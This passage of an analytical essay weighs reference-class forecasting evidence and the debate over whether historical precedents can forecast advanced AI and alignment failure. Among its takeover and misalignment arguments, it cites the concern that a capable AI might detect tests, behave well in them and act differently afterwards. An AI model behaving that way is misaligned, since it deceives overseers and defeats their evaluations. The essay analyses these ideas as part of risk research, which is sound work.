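The increase from 32% to 46% is encouraging, but it comes from only eight conflicts. Even if many experts forecast each one, a couple of conflicts that happened to have good precedents could account for much of the difference. The 60% figure calls for more caution because experts weren't randomly assigned to the group with two analogies and relevant experience. Those in the group may have known more about the conflict to begin with or been forecasting one of the easier ones.

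Experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in this kind of task. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary of related research from a professional society for operations research, reports that experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41%. It also mentions Green's earlier finding that having people role-play the parties to a conflict cut forecasting error by 47%. Structured analogies cut error by about a fifth, from 68% wrong to 54%. The two reductions come from different studies and aren't directly comparable, but analogies were clearly not the only way to improve on unaided experts.

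Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, compared forecasting from a few analogies with forecasting from a whole reference class. Their first test concerned private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies and hope to sell them at a profit. McKinsey describes a similar experiment in which a group at a private-equity company forecast an investment from the bottom up, tracing its path through each step and milestone. An investor might instead recall one or two familiar deals, or collect a larger set of similar ones. Lovallo and colleagues found that forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the investor already knew.

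This result bears directly on arguments about new technologies, since the analogies that come to mind first are likely to be the vivid or familiar ones. But investors have records of many earlier deals, all aimed at a financial return, which they can measure on a single scale. Feedback takes longer than it does with coursework, often months or years.

In the second test, Lovallo and colleagues found that a method they called similarity-based forecasting predicted film revenue better than regression did. Regression, a common method, estimates from past films how much revenue tends to change with features such as budget or genre. Similarity-based forecasting gives more weight to past films that resemble the new one. Suppose three past films earned $20 million, $30 million and $100 million, and the first two are similar enough to the new film to get double weight. A simple version of the method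 would forecast (2 × 20 + 2 × 30 + 100)/5, or $40 million, whereas an ordinary average would give $50 million.

Film studios are well suited to forecasting from past cases because they have many past films to choose from, and ticket sales show how accurate a forecast was within months of a release. Lovallo said in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that he had expected the research to make him rich.

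None of this requires a forecaster to throw away what they know about the new case. Lovallo and Kahneman suggested in 2003 that a studio executive could start with a personal guess and move it towards the average for similar films. The less reliable the executive's past guesses, the further it should move. If r is the correlation between past guesses and results, the standard formula is

estimate = class average + r × (guess − class average),

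assuming that guesses vary about as much as results do. When r is 0, the executive should use the class average, and when r is 1, the guess can stand. In their example the guess is $95 million, similar films average $40 million and r is 0.6, which gives $73 million. (They printed $62 million, because they applied the 0.6 to the class average instead of the guess. By their version, an executive whose guesses had always been perfect should ignore them.)

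### Training people to use comparison classes

The largest experiment tested whether people can learn to forecast from past cases on questions that have no obvious reference class. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored forecasting tournaments with 100 to 150 questions a year about world events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned forecasters to receive either less than an hour of training or none.

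One lesson was to look for comparison classes, their term for reference classes. To predict whether Greece would leave the euro, a forecaster might begin with how often countries have left currency unions, then adjust for what was happening in Greece. The forecasters had to find the past cases themselves, so the number and similarity of the cases varied from question to question. The outcome was usually known within months.

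The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores, which add up the squared errors for all possible answers to a question. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

Trained forecasters scored about 10% better than untrained ones in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%.) A 10% gain is small on any single question, like saying 71.5% instead of 70% in the forecast above. But it adds up over a hundred questions, which is a good result for an hour's work.

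It is less clear how much of that gain came from comparison classes, because the course also taught people to average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. In the first year, Chang and colleagues gave a separate group a different course, which taught forecasters to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and imagine best and worst cases. The 113 forecasters in this group improved by 11%, about the same as the 119 who had learned about comparison classes. The researchers merged the two courses from the second year on, so the later results don't show how much each contributed.

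Some further evidence favours comparison classes. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which of ten principles they had used to reach a forecast, and comparison classes had the clearest link with accuracy. The scoring allowed for some questions being harder than others, so the link is probably not just due to people using comparison classes on easier questions. But better forecasters may have been more likely to use them, and Chang and colleagues caution against concluding that the other lessons did nothing.

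### When past cases helped

Forecasts improved most clearly when forecasters had several past cases, knew how each had turned out, and could see why the new case might go the same way. Investors made better forecasts with a whole class of deals than with a few familiar ones, and the experts who best forecast conflicts had at least two analogies and first-hand knowledge of the closest one. The students' past record affected their forecasts only once they had worked out what it implied for the new assignment. The tutorial experiment showed that, even then, a close resemblance did not guarantee a better forecast.

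Past cases also helped partly because forecasts made without them were poor. Unaided experts did little better than chance on the eight conflicts, and the thesis students were wrong by three weeks on average. Past cases add less when people already forecast well, as the Christmas shoppers who simply named a date did.

Researchers could detect these gains only because results came quickly. The students finished within days or months and most tournament questions closed within a year, so researchers could score hundreds of forecasts and find a modest average improvement. The curriculum project took eight years and produced one outcome. How closely the cases resemble each other matters just as much, and Yudkowsky bases his objection on this. As LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* summarises it, one year's Christmas shopping resembles the last far more than the invention of the internet resembles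 the invention of agriculture.

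## The dispute over whether any reference class fits advanced AI

Yudkowsky has made this objection since at least 2005, most often against the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks past cases can inform forecasts of even very unusual events. The two argued about when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will change the world, and hardly discussed alignment. The debate still matters for alignment because speed affects whether people can correct their mistakes in time, and because anyone who cites a reference class for alignment faces the same objections.

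### The 2005 emails

In October 2005 the two disagreed on a mailing list about whether the advice in Kahneman and Lovallo's paper applied to AI. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that it did not. An outside view, he wrote, needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning that each case is like another roll of the same die. Kahneman's curriculum team had data close to this, because other teams had attempted nearly the same job and an expert could remember how they did. Nobody had such a record for advanced AI, so Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to give a numerical estimate of when it would arrive.

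Hanson suggested using past predictions of events that the forecaster described as unlike anything before as a reference class, and counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson must have had a good idea of what such data would show when he picked the class. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source lists predictions of unprecedented events, so whoever compiled the list would also have to decide what belonged on it, and would probably remember the cases that fitted their thesis.

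Hanson (2005), replying under the same title, wrote that people can do statistics on any dataset, but they introduce bias when they leave out cases because they know which way those cases would move the result. He also pointed out that Kahneman and Lovallo never asked for near-identical cases. They had warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have useful information about similar ones. Hanson thought inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as a simple formula that adds up a few factors often predicts better than an expert's intuition.

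Forecasting experiments support Hanson's general point. The conflicts that Green and Armstrong gave their experts were far from identical to the analogies the experts proposed, yet structured analogies still made the forecasts more accurate. But an administrator kept the experts from steering the result. Hanson's proposal for AI had no such safeguard, so Yudkowsky's worry about choosing a reference class after the question is posed still applies.

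Yudkowsky's position also had a gap. He said an outside view works when the reference class is obvious, but declined to give criteria for this because he thought people would only argue about whether their favourite class met them. He may be right, but without criteria each side can find its own class obvious.

### Three classes for one event

A few years later, a pseudonymous writer called taw restarted the argument on the online forum LessWrong. The subject was the "singularity", a sudden break with past trends that many people expect machine intelligence to cause. taw grouped belief in the singularity with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. In the comments on an earlier post, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009), taw had claimed that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best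 inside view people can realistically manage.

Hanson used a reference class with a very different record. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he described history as a few long eras of steady growth, each of which gave way quite suddenly to a much faster one. The doubling times below come from Yudkowsky's summary in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). The last column divides each era's doubling time by the next one's.

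| Era | Start | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | Human population | 230,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | Farming population | 860 years | About 270 times |
| Industry | About 1730 | World economy | 58 years at first, now about 15 | About 57 times |

The world economy now doubles every 15 years. If the next era is 60 to 250 times faster, as Hanson's rounded figures for the last two jumps suggest, it will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's own forecast was faster, at a week to a month. Either rate would be an extraordinary change, though it would occur across the whole economy.

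Hanson's estimate of when the next jump in growth will come depended on which eras he compared. By his count, the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry. If the eras are alike, the next jump is already overdue. Brains doubled sixteen times before humans appeared, and by that standard he would expect the jump around 2075. He called it foolish to ignore these patterns or to be confident that all of them will continue.

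Yudkowsky offered a third class, although he had a low opinion of arguing from reference classes. It consists of fundamental changes in how complex designs come about. There have been two, the origin of life and the point when humans began designing complex things, which only evolution had done before. He drew no numerical estimates from them, but concluded that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will prove far too cautious.

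| | taw | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Jumps to a faster rate of growth | New ways of producing complex designs |
| Past members | Failed prophecies, such as the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel | The starts of hunting, farming and industry, and perhaps earlier jumps | The origin of life and the start of human design |
| Forecast | No new world arrives | The whole economy starts doubling within weeks or months | One AI improves itself rapidly and outgrows everything else |

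These classes partly address different questions. taw counted beliefs, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky counted changes that happened, so their lists contain no failures. A list of growth jumps may suggest how fast the next one would be, but it doesn't show how often people who predict a jump are right. taw's class does address that, but the figure of 0% requires leaving out anyone who correctly expected industry to transform the world. A class of failures also makes every first success look impossible. In 1902, the same method would have given the Wright brothers no chance of flying a powered aeroplane.

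Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". A commenter under taw's 2009 post gave a simpler example. Someone who meets a bear could infer that it is harmless because most land mammals are, or that it is dangerous because most carnivorous predators are. Defending reference classes, taw replied, half joking, that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, which makes that class even safer than land mammals. taw then introduced a third class, animals bigger than oneself, and called those quite dangerous.

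Another commenter suggested combining the classes into a narrower one. This works for the bear, since there are many large carnivorous mammals and people know how they behave, but it fails for AI because no past event is in all three classes.

### Why the outcome would settle it

Yudkowsky pointed out that people would choose an analogy to fit whatever happened. If one AI rapidly improved itself and left the rest of the world behind, they would say it had been like the origin of life and unlike the invention of agriculture. If the whole economy sped up, they would say the reverse. If nothing much happened, they would compare the excitement to the Book of Daniel. People would learn which similarity mattered only from the outcome, so they could not have used it to predict the outcome.

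This is a good objection to anyone who treats similarity alone as evidence, but it goes too far if it means that nobody can compare the classes in advance. Hanson's class implies that gains will spread through the economy, while Yudkowsky's implies that they will stay mostly inside one system. People could see which was happening well before either process finished, though perhaps not early enough to do much about it.

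Yudkowsky also supplied the test that was missing in 2005. He wrote that an outside view works when the new case differs from the old ones no more than the old ones differ from each other, and when similar forces are at work in all of them. His example was a student who plans to finish an assignment eight days early. The student had planned to finish the last three at least nine days early, but finished them one or two days early. It is reasonable to ignore the plan and predict one day early this time, because the same student, with the same habits, is doing the same kind of work.

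The more varied a class is, the more easily a new case passes the first half of this test. Hanson's class includes early animal brains and modern factories, which have so little in common that an AI may not stand out among them. The case for rejecting his class must therefore rest mainly on the requirement about similar forces, and whether similar forces drove the rise of brains, farming and industry is a question about causes.

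Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, added that when everyone comes up with a different "obvious" reference class, the new case is probably too different from the old ones. Hanson compared the singularity to the start of farming, taw compared it to failed prophecies, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it to the steady improvement of computer chips. Yudkowsky also doubted that a handful of past transitions could justify a forecast as specific as a doubling time within a given range. That doubt seems justified for Hanson's numbers, but less so for his broader suggestion that growth could speed up a great deal.

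### Measured trends and their causes

Yudkowsky's alternative is to reason from causes and accept vague predictions. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he applied this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every eighteen months. Kurzweil had extended the trend at the same pace far beyond the point where computers would outdo human brains. But the engineers who had produced the trend were humans thinking at a constant speed. Yudkowsky argued that if the engineers were programs running on the chips, better chips would make them think faster and the trend should speed up.

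A naive calculation shows how much. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then run twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months,

by which time computing speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky did not believe this figure, since chips have physical limits. He believed only that progress should go faster than before.

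He compared this reasoning with a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that inflation rose fairly regularly when unemployment fell, but they had observed this while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank abandoned that goal to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists have to model whatever produces the pattern, because the pattern may not hold under the new policy.

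Hanson distrusted this approach because theories are so easy to invent. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he argued that people should show that a new concept is useful for familiar topics, where they can check it, before applying it to the distant future. In a 2010 comment on Yudkowsky's post, he agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and wrote that what matters is how well grounded their abstractions are. He said outside views tend to use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use hidden quantities and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to consider what the words "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well earlier forecasters had done using them.

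Yudkowsky responded by proposing to remove the labels, list the underlying events as plain facts, and see how much can be inferred from them about the future event. He thought this would show that we can learn very little about an AI that rewrites its own code from the fact that farming populations doubled every 860 years.

A commenter under the 2008 essay pointed out a weakness in the causal argument. Chip designers already relied heavily on computers, and each generation of chips needed more machine help than the last just to keep the same pace, because the easy improvements had gone. Faster engineers might therefore run into harder problems. Engineers who think a million times faster could probably overcome the extra difficulty, so the objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but it shows that a causal argument can omit an important cause. The commenter admitted that people had noticed this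 cause only in hindsight. Another commenter complained that nobody can refute a prediction without a date, and Yudkowsky replied that he could not produce a date from nothing.

I think Hanson asked the better question, but it also raises problems for his own reference class. Economists can measure the world economy's growth since 1950 quite well. Estimates of growth among hunters two million years ago are much rougher, and Hanson wrote that the picture becomes more speculative the further back one looks. Past growth is also a poor guide if what drives it changes, as Hanson expects it to when machines replace human workers.

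### What an outside view can correct

In *The Outside View isn't magic*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017) says he thinks outside views work because they correct two kinds of error. One is an incomplete model, as when a planner leaves out the things that usually delay projects. The other is human bias, such as people's optimism about their own plans. Planners who repeatedly face the same kind of project tend to add what their model missed, but the bias usually remains.

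On this account, reference class tennis ends once people understand the mechanism. Armstrong's example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for higher test scores, schools will find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. It is easier to ask whether the people with a reason to distort a measure are able to do so than to argue about whether a new policy belongs with past failures of this kind. A central bank can safely target national output, for example, because no shoe factory gains by falsifying its tiny share of the total.

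Armstrong doubted that any mechanism connects Hanson's growth eras, because there are only a few of them, Hanson may have selected the ones that fit, and historians can explain each transition by local causes. A commenter replied that the last three may have had a common cause in the way innovations spread, perhaps because denser populations allowed more division of labour. Armstrong asked whether a new trove of documents about the Industrial Revolution would change anyone's view of the agricultural revolution, and the commenter said that a large enough trove might. They did not agree, but historians could investigate whether there was a common cause.

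Armstrong accepted outside views of human bias even across very different eras, since these require only that people remain biased in the same way. For most of history, for instance, doctors were educated, authoritative and useless, which is a reason to ask for a track record before trusting any confident expert. This applies to AI forecasters too, but it doesn't show which of them to doubt, since those who are sure alignment will fail and those who are sure it will succeed could both be overconfident.

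### Whether to drop the term

By 2021 people were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed the uses he had heard, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both included one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

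Kokotajlo's main complaint was that other methods called "the outside view" gained undeserved credibility from the experiments on reference classes. A person who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset or may just find the idea weird, and listeners cannot tell which. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead. He had no objection to reference classes, but he wanted people to say "analogy" when they had only a few loosely similar cases.

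A later review on LessWrong defended the term. The reviewer had found the distinction useful in practice, and argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism" and nobody proposes dropping them. The reviewer suggested that forecasters say more precisely what they mean and ask others to do the same. Kokotajlo called this moderate proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Both proposals would help with arguments about alignment, because once someone names the past cases, other people can check how many there are and who chose them.

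### The charge that no evidence could count

In May 2026, *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) made a criticism from the other direction, arguing that people who worry about AI can dismiss any precedent by imagining a system so powerful that the precedent no longer applies. When a sceptic observes that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they can reply that superintelligence will be more capable and more alien. They can likewise answer the observation that shortages of computing power hold AI research back by saying that a clever enough system will find a way round them. AgentMa argued that no observation of present systems can refute such claims, and that this is why informed people who share the same facts can put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%.

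The charge is fair when people answer every precedent with "AI is different". It is weaker against people who name a particular difference and say what should follow from it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that AI will take decades to spread because people fear its mistakes. It cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler", went offline briefly, and came back to users who kept asking it factual questions. The paper argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. This argument rests on events that have already happened, and slow adoption would count against it. Because it concerns how people behave, it doesn't show that superintelligence will be hard to align.

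People also use the argument to support optimistic conclusions. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, an essay from August 2025, urges readers to attempt more ambitious projects because old success rates come from people who worked without AI. A mathematician replied that AI tools sped up their work by a factor of 1.25 at best, and asked for examples of people who had gained a factor of five or more. One person's guess is weak evidence, and the tools keep improving, but researchers can measure such gains. Claims about systems that do not exist yet are much harder to test, and AgentMa's criticism applies mainly to those claims.

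AgentMa then argued that philosophical arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record. This is itself an appeal to a reference class, and Yudkowsky's 2005 objection applies to it because AgentMa did not list such arguments or count how many failed. The essay's main example is the factions of the Russian Revolution, who argued intensely about many questions but overlooked what turned out to matter for economic development.

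AgentMa added that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. Luci, a commenter that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, replied under the original post that this argument applies equally to both sides, because people who cannot be sure that AI escapes a reference class also cannot be sure that it belongs with coerced populations or past technologies. Luci concluded that people should be very uncertain, and that uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is a reason for caution.

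Luci's first point is right about confident claims, but it does not make every comparison equally good. The conclusion about caution needs a further premise, since how much caution is worthwhile depends on its downsides. Another commenter, Vivek S, suggested that the history of technology is a fairly good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but not to whether AI will take power from people. For the second question, Vivek S saw no real alternative to conceptual argument.

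### What each side has to concede

In experiments, using past cases improved forecasts of students' deadlines and investors' deals. Those results do not support using four eras of growth or a collection of failed prophecies as a reference class for advanced AI. Anyone who derives a number from such a class should be as uncertain about the number as about the choice of class.

Those who reject every reference class rely on causal arguments, which have no proven record on this question either. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and can easily go wrong. He still preferred to argue about causes because he had some idea of how to check a proposed cause against evidence, but no idea what to do when two people picked different classes. That is a good reason to discuss causes, but it also means he should name observations that would count against his own account.

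It also limits how he can use history. Viking 1 can illustrate a fault that nobody can repair, but a single lander is not evidence of how often such faults happen.

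## Precedents cited for pessimism

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses the losses of Viking 1 and another spacecraft, along with a lost war, to explain why a project is much harder when a bad enough failure rules out a second attempt. Pessimists also cite human evolution as a sign that training will not produce the goals developers intend, and past conquests as a sign that people could not resist an AI with other goals.

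### Projects with one chance

Nobody could repair a lander on Mars by hand, so NASA's engineers built Viking 1 to accept new software by radio. The lander had worked for six years when an update in 1982 cut off contact. Engineers worked out where its antenna might be pointing and tried to reach it, but failed. Yudkowsky compares the radio updates to an aeroplane's wings, which hold it up without making it weightless. The radio link likewise let engineers change the lander's software but left it too far away to repair by hand.

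He argues that in AI, too, a method of correcting errors can itself break. A commenter under the essay replied that more care on Earth could have prevented this particular fault, so it did not take a Mars mission to reveal it. Another pointed out that the engineers were short of time, because that type of battery does not survive running completely flat. Viking 1 was also NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and the landing worked, so the same mission is a precedent for getting something difficult right the first time.

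Mars Observer is a better example of a fault that careful people could not find in advance. NASA approved the mission in 1984, spent $813 million on it and launched it in 1992. NASA lost contact with the probe after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost exactly, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers are in a much worse position, because they understand how their systems work internally far less well than NASA understood fuel.

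But he also says that space engineers succeed more often than not, so Mars Observer is not typical of its class. A former aerospace engineer in the comments gave figures for cubesats, very small satellites that universities and companies build from standard parts. Up to about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The share later fell to around 20%, partly because some companies launched many copies of one design and partly because builders could buy components that had already flown. Nobody could repair these satellites in orbit, yet earlier attempts still made later ones more reliable. This is decent evidence that experience helps with projects that get one chance. It applies to AI only to the extent that new models resemble older ones as closely as new satellites resemble earlier ones.

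The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929 to prevent a sudden German victory. French commanders expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the wooded Ardennes, which would leave time to bring up troops. They set aside war games that suggested otherwise. In May 1940 German forces crossed faster than the commanders had expected, and France fell within weeks.

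Yudkowsky uses this case to answer people who say that AI developers will get many tries. French soldiers had many chances to stop German soldiers, and no single skirmish decided the war, but France's preparations as a whole were a single attempt to survive it. He also uses the case against the idea that gradual change is safe. The Germans crossed the border one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions.

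Some commenters, citing military historians, thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the Maginot Line. France built it to push any German attack north into Belgium, where the French army could meet it in one decisive battle. Much of the fighting took place there, and the army lost. Yudkowsky's main point still holds because the strategy failed either way, but blaming the fortifications would be the wrong lesson. France also regained its independence because other countries kept fighting, whereas humanity would have no allies left to free it if a superintelligence defeated everyone.

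A more serious objection in the comments is that Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked. If both sides get a single attempt and one of them wins, having one chance cannot by itself make failure likely. Another commenter added that the odds between two intelligent players are closer to even in a single contest than in a series. A player who wins 60% of single games wins 68% of best-of-five matches, so the weaker player should prefer a single game. The argument from one chance therefore needs a separate argument that alignment is hard, and much less of the essay is about that.

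### How much earlier attempts teach

A "first critical try" is the first attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. One commenter asked whether this applies to every threat of extinction, since nobody can learn from being extinct. Another gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If a mission to deflect it misses and there is time to launch another, the first mission was not a critical try, although the asteroid still imposes a deadline. Launching a superintelligence would be a critical try if it could stop people from launching a better one.

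In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky suggests that alignment may have simple solutions, which people could find given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares this to the history of neural networks, most of which used a complicated function called a sigmoid for decades, until researchers found that a much simpler one, max(x, 0), works better. He does not claim that alignment is impossible, but he worries that people will have to make the first critical try without knowing the simple solutions.

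The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments beforehand. He says researchers can, for instance, build small models of alignment failures and study deception before AI systems are good at it. He also argues that developers need not leap from weak systems to strong ones, because they can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

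Christiano still worries that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it until too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one. The Chernobyl reactor, which Yudkowsky mentions in passing, may be a precedent for the institutional problem. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had calculated how a reactor of that type could explode under the conditions that later caused the accident. The authorities considered the fix too expensive and told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control room did not display the number that operators needed to watch. If that account is right, engineers understood the danger in time, but their institutions did not fix it.

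In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky denies that he ever thought earlier experiments were useless. A defender compared the dispute to an artist asking whether selling paintings will cover this month's rent. Saying that paintings bring in money doesn't answer the artist, who wants to know whether they bring in enough. Sam Marks, one of the critics, agreed that there will be critical tries but expected work on weaker AI to lower the chance of catastrophe substantially. Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics measured how much of that work will carry over, so the historical cases don't resolve the central disagreement.

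In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith further distinguishes facing a critical try from being likely to fail it. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. A pessimist therefore has to show that safe experiments on AI will not be similar enough to real conditions.

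Carlsmith also thinks people might avoid some critical tries. If the rest of the world stays strong enough that no single AI could take over, people could notice a misaligned AI and learn from the failure. It would be harder to prevent a takeover by many AI systems acting together, especially if people rely on some of those systems to restrain the others.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier proposed dropping the term "outside view", argued that safe experiments might mislead because a capable AI, unlike a rocket, might try to work out whether it is being tested, then behave well in the test and differently afterwards. If so, space probes are too favourable a comparison, since NASA's engineers never had to worry about equipment deliberately deceiving them.

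In the same comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo guessed that a single critical try would succeed about two times in three if the only other problem were the usual optimism of people about their own projects. But he expects several such tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If the tries are independent, the chance of succeeding at two in a row is

(2/3)² = 4/9, or 44%,

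and the chance of succeeding at three is 30%. Two thirds is only a guess, however, and the tries may not be independent. Whatever made the first one succeed, such as a good method for detecting deception, could well help with the second, and the chance of passing both would then be higher than 44%.

### Evolution and human goals

Natural selection favoured people whose genes led them to have more surviving children, yet people do not want as many children as possible, and they use contraception. Selection also gave them a taste for sweet food, which used to be a good guide to energy, but they now sweeten their drinks with sucralose, which provides no energy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI.

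Developers train an AI model by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers step by step in whatever direction improves the model's score, rather than by writing its goals directly. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares these numbers to a person's DNA, which nobody can read well enough to predict how the person will behave. A model trained to be helpful might therefore acquire a different goal that coincided with being helpful during training, and pursue it in unwelcome ways once circumstances change. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes the comparison between gradient descent and evolution as the book's primary argument that methods based on gradient descent will fail.

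Reviewers disagreed about how much the comparison with evolution proves. Transformer's *Book Review* called the analogies to evolution "elegant", including the one about sweeteners. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* found the step from human tastes to seriously misaligned AI "barely justified", and *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* suggested that the analogy may hide more than it shows. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubted the analogy because no engineer oversaw evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, check its progress, try clever test cases and change the process.

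Human evolution included no test of whether early humans would still want children in a world with contraception, and no way to correct them if they would not. It resembles training by a developer who never checks how a model behaves in new situations. The precedent is good evidence that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens when someone is trying to prevent it. Developers' ability to test and correct models doesn't make the precedent irrelevant, because they can only correct the problems they notice.

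Some pessimists also cite human evolution as a precedent for sudden improvement. Human abilities changed little for a very long time and then grew enormously within a few thousand years. If AI improved as suddenly, methods that had aligned weaker systems might all fail at once, an event sometimes called a "sharp left turn". Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks.

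In most animals, almost everything an individual learns dies with it, and only genes pass to the next generation. Human culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. The figures are rough, but the conclusion does not depend on them much. Culture produced a huge gain by preserving learning that had previously been lost. AI developers have no similar gain available, because they already use most of their computing power on one long training run and keep the result.

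Pope makes a related point about goals. Pessimists say that evolution trained humans in one environment and that those humans then misbehaved in another. Pope replies that ancestral and modern humans are different people, and that each person's brain starts learning afresh in the surroundings they are born into. Modern people are therefore the product of a new training run with different data, and their differences from their ancestors do not show that a trained model will change its behaviour when it meets something new.

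To explain why the cause of a failure matters so much, Pope imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company have been using landmines as hubcaps. He concludes that other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this about the safety of their own cars. Pope still thinks AI could improve quickly once AI systems contribute heavily to AI research. But he expects a less abrupt change than the one humans went through, and thinks developers could run experiments on it in advance.

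*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that hardly any reference class would meet this standard, since the causes of past events rarely apply to AI in exactly the same form. It also argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to spread their genes as widely as possible, everyone would count that as good news about AI. On its view, the opposite observation must therefore count as at least somewhat bad news.

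The test shows that evolution provides some evidence, but not how much. Pope could answer that once the cause is known and clearly absent from AI, neither observation should change anyone's mind. That answer depends on being sure of the cause, and his account of it is open to doubt. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, for example when the young imitate their parents, so this was not entirely new in humans. The jump may owe more to fire, language or the first appearance of culture itself. Pope's explanation could still be roughly right, since speech carries far more information than imitation does, but it is not certain enough to reduce the evidence to zero.

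The *Response* also argued that the idea of modern humans as a new training run is not reassuring. If goals depend heavily on the details of each run, developers who train a more capable model with new data and methods cannot assume that it will share its predecessor's goals.

Christiano suggests comparing AI training to animal breeding instead of natural selection, because developers deliberately shape what they train. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way across the current range of human abilities, though he thinks the process would plausibly break down at some level far beyond that. Breeding is the better comparison in the respect that matters, since breeders and developers both choose what to select for and look at the results. It supports more optimism about the near future than evolution does, but no clear conclusion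 about superintelligence.

Evolution is easier to defend as an example of something researchers can establish in other ways. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* notes that a system trained to earn a reward will not necessarily have the goal of earning it, and that evolution illustrates this well, though other examples would also do. Researchers can also check whether the comparison predicts anything besides disaster. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists several matches. For example, bacteria that have evolved resistance to an antibiotic tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria when the antibiotic is absent, and neural networks trained to withstand attacks generally perform worse overall. These matches are encouraging, but people already knew the results when they compiled the list, so a prediction made in advance would be a better test.

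### Stronger groups displacing weaker ones

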